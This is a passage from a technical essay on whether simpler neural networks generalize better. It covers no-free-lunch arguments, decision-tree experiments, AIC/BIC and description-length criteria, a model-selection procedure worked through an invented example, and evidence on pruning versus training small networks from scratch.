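The claim that real data are structured is easier to test. Goldblum and colleagues begin with the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that all learners are equally accurate on average if every labelling is equally likely. In the problem with 128 inputs, for example, exactly half of the functions that fit the 64 training labels output yes for any given new input. If these functions are all equally likely to be the target, every learner will be wrong on half of the new inputs on average, even one that favors simplicity.

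Almost no possible labelling of a dataset can be compressed much, but Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of many real datasets to far fewer bits than encoding them by uniform guessing would take. This rules out the assumption that every labelling is equally likely. It supports preferring simplicity less than it seems to, because a network of fixed size that predicts labels better than chance can compress them once there are enough of them. The compression is therefore partly further evidence that networks can learn these datasets, which is what needs explaining.

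"The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in ..." (Goldblum et al., 2023) tests convolutional networks on data they were not designed for. It arranges the columns of tabular data, such as records used to predict airline delays, as pixels in an image and trains small networks on the results. The networks predicted well even though neighboring pixels had no meaningful relationship, and bounds based on the networks' compressed size accounted for most of this performance. This suggests that problems from unrelated fields share some structure that suits neural networks. However, people chose to publish these datasets for machine learning, so they may be easier to learn than most.

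Even with shared structure, the choice of description language matters, because the code that gives the shortest description depends on how the input is arranged. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels of CIFAR-10 images but kept the labels the same, the fully connected network had a better generalization bound than the convolutional one.

Others defend a preference for simplicity only within a particular field. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs have specific statistical regularities, including correlations among many pixels, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. This argument is more credible than a claim about the whole world, but it lacks the generality that made Occam's razor attractive. It may not even be an argument for simplicity, since it depends on how well the network's bias matches the images.

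For some problems, a very simple solution should arouse suspicion. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a trivial solution is unlikely to exist for a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades. If a simple system seems to succeed, even on held-out data, it may be using a shortcut. The paper proposes training a small network to detect such shortcuts.

The assumption that real data are structured is reasonable for ordinary image classification, but it is too general to rank two architectures. In the invented example, the middle and large networks both learned the structure in the same images. Deciding which has the better bias for those images requires evidence about the networks themselves, such as their held-out errors or learning curves.

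### Evidence from decision trees

Researchers tested the razor on simpler models long before these debates. A decision tree classifies an example through a series of tests, and its size is easy to count. Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, built every tree that fitted their training data perfectly, so fit could not explain any difference in accuracy. On several artificial tasks, the smallest trees were less accurate than slightly larger ones. According to Webb, further experiments showed that preferring small trees worked well when the target was simple, and preferring larger trees worked well when it was complex. Mingard and colleagues found a similar dependence on the target in networks 30 years later.

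Webb (1996) attacked the razor more directly in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*. He took decision trees grown by C4.5, a standard program, and added branches that did not change any prediction on the training data. He chose the branches by assuming that similar objects usually belong to the same class. For example, a tree might give one label to a large region that has no training examples in one corner. If the examples nearest that corner have a different label, a new branch can give the corner that label instead. Across a variety of common learning tasks, the larger trees were more accurate on unseen data, on average, than the originals.

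Webb's result is strong evidence against the general claim that, when two classifiers fit the training data equally well, the one with fewer parts predicts better. It does not show that larger trees are always better, because Webb chose the extra branches carefully and the result is an average over tasks. There is no reason to expect that adding branches at random would improve predictions.

In his 1999 review, *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery*, Domingos attacked the theory behind the predictive reading. Sterkenburg reports two of his objections: a small set of complicated hypotheses gets the same guarantee as an equally small set of simple ones, and capacity can be very different from the number of parameters, as it is for the sine curves. Sterkenburg accepts both points but still considers low capacity a reasonable kind of simplicity. His defense therefore covers choosing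 a small family in advance, but Domingos's criticism of preferring an individual classifier because it looks simple still holds.

Domingos's criticism applies directly to neural networks because it does not depend on the kind of model. C4.5 grows trees very differently from the way gradient descent trains networks, so Webb's accuracy results do not apply directly. But adding units to a network that already fits its training data exactly has a closely similar effect, often lowering error on new data without changing that fit.

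Webb's result also shows that whether a model counts as simple depends on the measure. *Decision tree grafting*, a later summary, compares the effect of the added branches to averaging many trees, which makes predictions depend less on the particular training sample. Averaging trees reduces the effective number of parameters, as Curth and colleagues measured it. Webb's enlarged trees could therefore be simpler by that measure even though they have more branches.

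Webb still thought that Occam's razor would often be useful for practical reasons, because simple hypotheses are easier to understand, communicate and use.

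## What to do when the criteria disagree

No general argument shows which measure of simplicity to trust, so when the criteria favor different networks, whoever is choosing has to work out why. The table lists each method's scores for the invented example. Lower is better in every row, and a dash means the example has no figure.

| Invented example | Small | Middle | Large | Guessing | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
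| Validation error | 14.0% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 90% | Middle and large, tied on the paired test |
| Half the AIC (nats) | 65,000 | 271,000 | 11,000,050 | 115,129 | Small |
| Half the BIC (nats) | 329,600 | 1,461,700 | 59,508,800 | 115,129 | Guessing |
| Two-part code, 8 bits per weight (bits) | 487,213 | 2,161,443 | 88,000,072 | 166,096 | Guessing |
| Prequential code, 4,000 labels (bits) | 8,061 | – | 8,261 | 13,288 | Small |
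| Prequential code, 50,000 labels (bits) | 47,861 | – | 34,961 | 166,096 | Large |
| Minus log evidence, α = 1 (nats) | – | 33,000 | 32,850 | 115,129 | Large |
| Minus log evidence, α = 0.01 (nats) | – | 51,421 | 51,731 | 115,129 | Middle |

Every network and the guessing baseline come first in at least one row. Choosing whichever wins the most rows would be a mistake, because some of these scores are wrong and others measure something the chooser may not care about.

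### Three causes of conflict

The criteria can favor different networks because they answer different questions. Validation estimates which network predicts best after training on all 50,000 images. The total prequential code length measures how well each network predicted the labels as it learned, starting from the first one. BIC is meant to find the smallest candidate that contains the true model. At 4,000 labels, the invented small network has the shorter total code but the large one already predicts better, and a more careful calculation would not reconcile the two results. Someone who will train once and then use the network should go by the predictions after training. The total code length matters more if the system has to label images from the first day while it is still learning.

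**A failed approximation.** AIC and validation both estimate how well a network predicts new data, so when they differ wildly, one of them is wrong. AIC predicted a loss of 220 nats per image for the invented large network, but the network labels 94% of validation images correctly, so AIC is wrong. BIC approximates minus the log evidence, so it can be checked against the Laplace estimate of the same quantity. For the large network, BIC gives 59.5 million nats, about 1,800 times the Laplace estimate with α = 1. The Laplace estimate has problems too, but BIC applies its full penalty to millions of weights that the data barely determine.

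Criteria may disagree because a code or prior was badly chosen. The two-part code needs 88 million bits for the large network because it lists every weight separately. The prequential code conveys the same labels with the same architecture in 34,961 bits, so the two-part code's length reflects the code more than the network. Nobody can avoid this by using the best possible code because, as Grunwald explains, no program can compute the length of the shortest description of arbitrary data. People have to use a more limited code that misses some regularities. The two evidence rows have the same kind of problem because changing the prior reverses the order.

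You can test for the last two causes by comparing a criterion's prediction with the held-out loss and by repeating the calculation with another reasonable code or prior. If the criteria still disagree after both checks, they are probably measuring different things.

### Why one rule cannot have the virtues of both AIC and BIC

AIC and BIC can also disagree even where their approximations work well, because they have different aims. For ordinary statistical models, BIC is consistent, meaning that its probability of choosing the smallest true model approaches one as the data grow, while AIC is minimax-rate optimal, meaning that its worst-case prediction error shrinks as fast as any method's could (Zhang, Yang and Ding, 2023, *Information criteria for model selection*).

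AIC and BIC both add a penalty for each parameter to twice the training loss. The penalty is 2 for AIC and ln n for BIC, where n is the number of training examples. If a model can already represent the true distribution, a useless extra parameter will still fit noise, and this lowers twice the training loss by more than 2 about 16% of the time, however large the sample. AIC keeps the parameter in those cases. BIC keeps it in 0.9% of cases with 1,000 examples and 0.1% with 50,000, and the rate approaches zero as the sample grows.

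If the extra parameter is useful but weak, with a true value three times the standard error of its estimate, leaving it out adds nine times as much squared error as estimating it. With 50,000 examples, BIC leaves it out about 61% of the time and AIC about 6%. BIC's threshold rises with n, so the worst-case error from leaving a parameter out grows relative to the error from estimating it. Consistency requires λ to grow without limit, while the best worst-case rate requires it to stay bounded.

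A better-designed penalty does not remove the conflict. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that any consistent criterion must have a suboptimal worst-case rate for estimating a regression function. Bayesian model averaging does not reach the best rate either. Van Erven and colleagues prove that their switching method is consistent and learns at the optimal rate, but this does not contradict Yang's result. Their results on rates mainly concern problems where no candidate is exactly true, such as approximating a smooth curve with histograms, while Yang's proof concerns the worst case when one candidate is true.

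A weaker combination is possible. A criterion is efficient if, for any one fixed source of data, the loss of the model it selects approaches the lowest loss among the candidates. The bridge criterion, which Jie Ding and colleagues published in 2018, is efficient whether or not the candidates include the true model. It adds a penalty of n^(2/3)/k for the k-th parameter. With 1,000 examples, the penalty is 100 for the first parameter, 10 for the tenth and 1 for the hundredth, compared with a constant 6.9 per parameter for BIC and 2 for AIC. The penalty for an extra parameter is therefore smaller when the best model needs many parameters than when a few are enough.

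Zhang, Yang and Ding consider the common advice to use AIC for prediction and BIC for explanation too simple. If a few effects are strong and the rest are negligible, BIC can predict much better than AIC, as it did in McInerney and Burke's simulation with 250 examples. In a pilot study looking for genes that might matter, AIC can be the better choice, because a follow-up study can discard false leads but cannot recover genes that the pilot missed. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* gives pairs of regression models in which BIC almost certainly selects the one with fewer parameters as the data grow, even though the other predicts better.

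The choice between AIC and BIC matters for small networks with many training examples per parameter. BIC suits someone who wants a list of relevant inputs that other researchers can reproduce, and AIC suits someone who needs protection against the worst case. For ordinary prediction, cross-validation can decide between the two models that AIC and BIC select. Neither formula works for the invented networks, because they have more parameters than training images.

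### A decision procedure

1. Before seeing any results, write down which score will decide and how much accuracy a cheaper network may lose. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025), for example, allowed a drop of at most 1% when deciding how heavily to prune.
2. Give each architecture the same tuning budget and several seeds, and compare them on the same held-out images. If one is better by clearly more than the tolerance, choose it. The other criteria are at best indirect forecasts of this result, so they should not overrule it.
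3. Declare a tie if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the tolerance. If the interval extends beyond it, the result is unresolved, and the chooser needs more labelled images or has to accept the risk.
4. Run the stress tests on the tied networks and drop any that fail on conditions they will meet in use. Choose among the rest by the cost of running them.
5. Measure the chosen network's error on the test set, once.

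In the invented example, the small network drops out at step 2 because it is 7.6 points behind even the middle one. The interval for the large network's advantage over the middle one runs from −0.15 to 0.95 points, so they tie if the tolerance is one point, but the result is unresolved if it is half a point. If the true gap is 0.4 points, bringing the top of the interval below 0.5 would take about 154,000 validation images. Averaging the two networks' predictions might do better than choosing one, but it requires running both.

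The procedure changes when labels are scarce. With 500 labelled images, holding out 100 gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points for a network with a 6% error rate, too large to separate most candidates. Bornschein and colleagues consider ordinary validation adequate when there is plenty of data and overfitting is not a major concern. Otherwise, cross-validation is the natural first choice because it still measures the error the chooser wants to minimize.

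If cross-validation leaves a tie, the prequential code can help break it, because it scores almost every label and uses the predicted probabilities instead of just counting mistakes. Anyone using it should calibrate the networks and check the last blocks separately in case an early lead is hiding a later disadvantage. Bayesian evidence is an option for small networks if the ranking holds under several plausible priors. It is a poor tiebreaker for large image networks, because Lotfi and colleagues found that networks with higher evidence sometimes had lower accuracy.

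Each criterion has warning signs that should make the chooser set its ranking aside.

| Criterion | Reasons to distrust its ranking |
|---|---|
| Validation | The winner changes with the seed, copies of training images turn up in the held-out set, or the held-out images differ from those the network will meet |
| AIC or BIC | Guessing beats a network that predicts held-out labels well, or AIC's forecast is far from the held-out loss |
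| Effective complexity | The measure varies as much between seeds as between architectures, or changes when someone rescales the weights without changing the outputs |
| Two-part code | A good predictor gets a longer code than guessing, or another reasonable code reverses the order |
| Prequential code | The learning curves cross, or calibrating the networks or reshuffling the images reverses the order |
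| Bayesian evidence | A different plausible prior reverses the order while the predictions hardly change |

### What the smaller network saves

The practical case for the smaller network depends on where it will run. Each parameter takes four bytes of storage at 32 bits and one byte at 8 bits. Computing time can't be calculated from the parameter count alone, because a convolutional filter uses the same weights at many positions. Suppose that the invented middle network needs 40 million multiplications per image and the large one 550 million, and that a rented processor does a trillion a second and costs $1 an hour.

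| Invented example | Middle network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Storage at 32 bits | 1.08 megabytes | 44 megabytes |
| Storage at 8 bits | 0.27 megabytes | 11 megabytes |
| Computing time per million images | 40 seconds | 550 seconds |
| Rent per million images | 1.1 cents | 15.3 cents |
| Estimated mistakes per million images | 64,000 | 60,000 |

On a small chip with one megabyte of memory, the choice is easy because the large network does not fit, and the middle one does if its weights take 8 bits each. On the rented processor, the middle network saves about 14 cents per million images and makes an estimated 4,000 more mistakes, so the large network is worth the extra rent if avoiding a mistake is worth more than 0.004 cents. The true difference could be anywhere from 1,500 fewer mistakes to 9,500 more, but with so little money at stake, even weak evidence that the large network is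 more accurate is a good reason to choose it. So a tie on the paired test is not always a reason to choose the smaller network.

Rounding the weights to 8 bits can change some predictions, so the chooser should repeat the validation on the rounded network.

### Training a large network and then compressing it

Someone who wants the large network's accuracy but lacks the resources to run it can train it and then shrink it, which adds a smaller network to the candidates.

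One way to get a simpler network from a large one is pruning, usually followed by fine-tuning, which is further training of what remains. Structured pruning removes whole filters, units or layers, leaving an ordinary smaller network. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero and leaves the layout as it was. Another way is distillation, in which a small network with its own architecture learns to match the large one's probabilities. These probabilities contain information that the labels don't, such as that a particular cat looks a little like a dog.

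Recent pruning methods can remove much of a network with little loss of accuracy. *Enhanced Structured Lasso Pruning with Class-wise Information* (2025) cut ResNet-50's parameters by 55% and its arithmetic by 57%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.03 points, to 76.12%. *One-Cycle Structured Pruning via Stability-Driven Subnetwork Search* (2025) combined training and pruning in one run and reached 75.49% with 57% less arithmetic, and training was 1.38 times as fast. But a small loss compared with the large network does not show that it was necessary to start with the large network. Testing that requires a comparison with the same small architecture trained directly from random weights.

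In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) compared pruning and fine-tuning a large image classifier with training the smaller architecture from scratch. For structured pruning, training from scratch usually did as well or better. A pruned ResNet-34 reached 72.29% on ImageNet after fine-tuning. The same architecture trained from scratch reached 72.55% with as many passes over the data as the large network had, and 72.91% with more. Liu and colleagues concluded that pruning was mainly useful for finding a good small architecture. For unstructured pruning on ImageNet, however, training from scratch did worse than fine-tuning.

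Whether a pruned network beats one trained from scratch depends on how long it is fine-tuned and at what learning rate. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-34 for 20 passes at a low, fixed learning rate. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reports that with 90 passes and a decaying learning rate, the pruned network beats the one trained from scratch. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) likewise found that the case against pruning mostly holds at a low fine-tuning learning rate but fails at a higher one. In tests reported in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023), fine-tuning the pruned network generally beat training from scratch, by a clear margin on ImageNet.

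The size of the final network may matter too. *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist* (2020) found that retraining a version of MobileNetV2, an already compact design, from scratch lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 69.0%. The paper suggests that pruned versions of ResNet and VGG do well when trained from scratch because they are still fairly large.

More recent results are also mixed. Abdullayev, Devanne and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Structured Pruning of Convolutional Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, pruned two architectures on 128 datasets. Pruning cut the larger one, InceptionTime, from an average of 2.1 million parameters to 540,000. The pruned networks were still significantly less accurate than the originals after fine-tuning, but showed no significant difference when the same layouts were trained from scratch. For the smaller architecture, the automatic method did not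 significantly beat giving every layer 16 filters, though accuracy fell clearly with 8 or 4. So trying a few widths by hand can be enough to find a good small network.

In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on language models. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of the parameters, and trained the rest on another 50 billion tokens. They also trained each pruned layout from random weights, once on the same 50 billion tokens and once on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight sets of questions.

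| What the pruning removed | Direct training, 50 billion tokens | Pruned, then 50 billion tokens | Direct training, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron) | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Units within layers (Minitron) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Units within layers (FLAP) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Layers and units (Sheared LLaMA) | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
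| Individual weights (SparseGPT) | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

Pruning was far better for someone who already had the large model and could train on only 50 billion more tokens. That advantage shrank as more parameters were removed and had almost vanished at 81%. Xu and colleagues conclude that longer direct training can catch up with structured pruning but not with the removal of individual weights. The table only partly supports this, because two of the four structured methods also kept a small lead. The same number of tokens can also take different amounts of computing. If computing is proportional to parameters times tokens, training a structured layout directly on 250 billion tokens takes about 40% less than the whole pruning process, because it never involves the large model.

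Removing individual weights gives good accuracy but saves less than the parameter count suggests. If someone cut the invented large network to 270,000 weights, as many as in the middle one, the weights would take 0.27 megabytes at 8 bits each, but recording their positions among the original 11 million would take at least another 0.23. The network also might not run any faster. On the processors that Xu and colleagues used, models with half their weights at zero ran at the same speed as full ones. Some Nvidia chips do run faster when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, such as two in every four weights.

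The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large untrained network often contains a sparse subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone, though often only from suitable starting weights. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) suggests using the large network to find such a subnetwork and then retraining it within the device's limits. But Liu and colleagues found that with a well-chosen learning rate, those starting weights did no better than random ones.

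In the invented example, shrinking the large network to the middle one's size would mean removing 97.5% of its parameters, far more than in most of these experiments. If the large network is already trained, structured pruning to a less extreme size and distillation into the middle architecture are both worth trying. If it isn't, training the middle network for longer takes less computing as a first attempt. Any compressed network then becomes another candidate, tested on the same validation images and with the same stress tests. The directly trained network should get as much computing as the compressed one used, including any used to train the large network specifically for compression.
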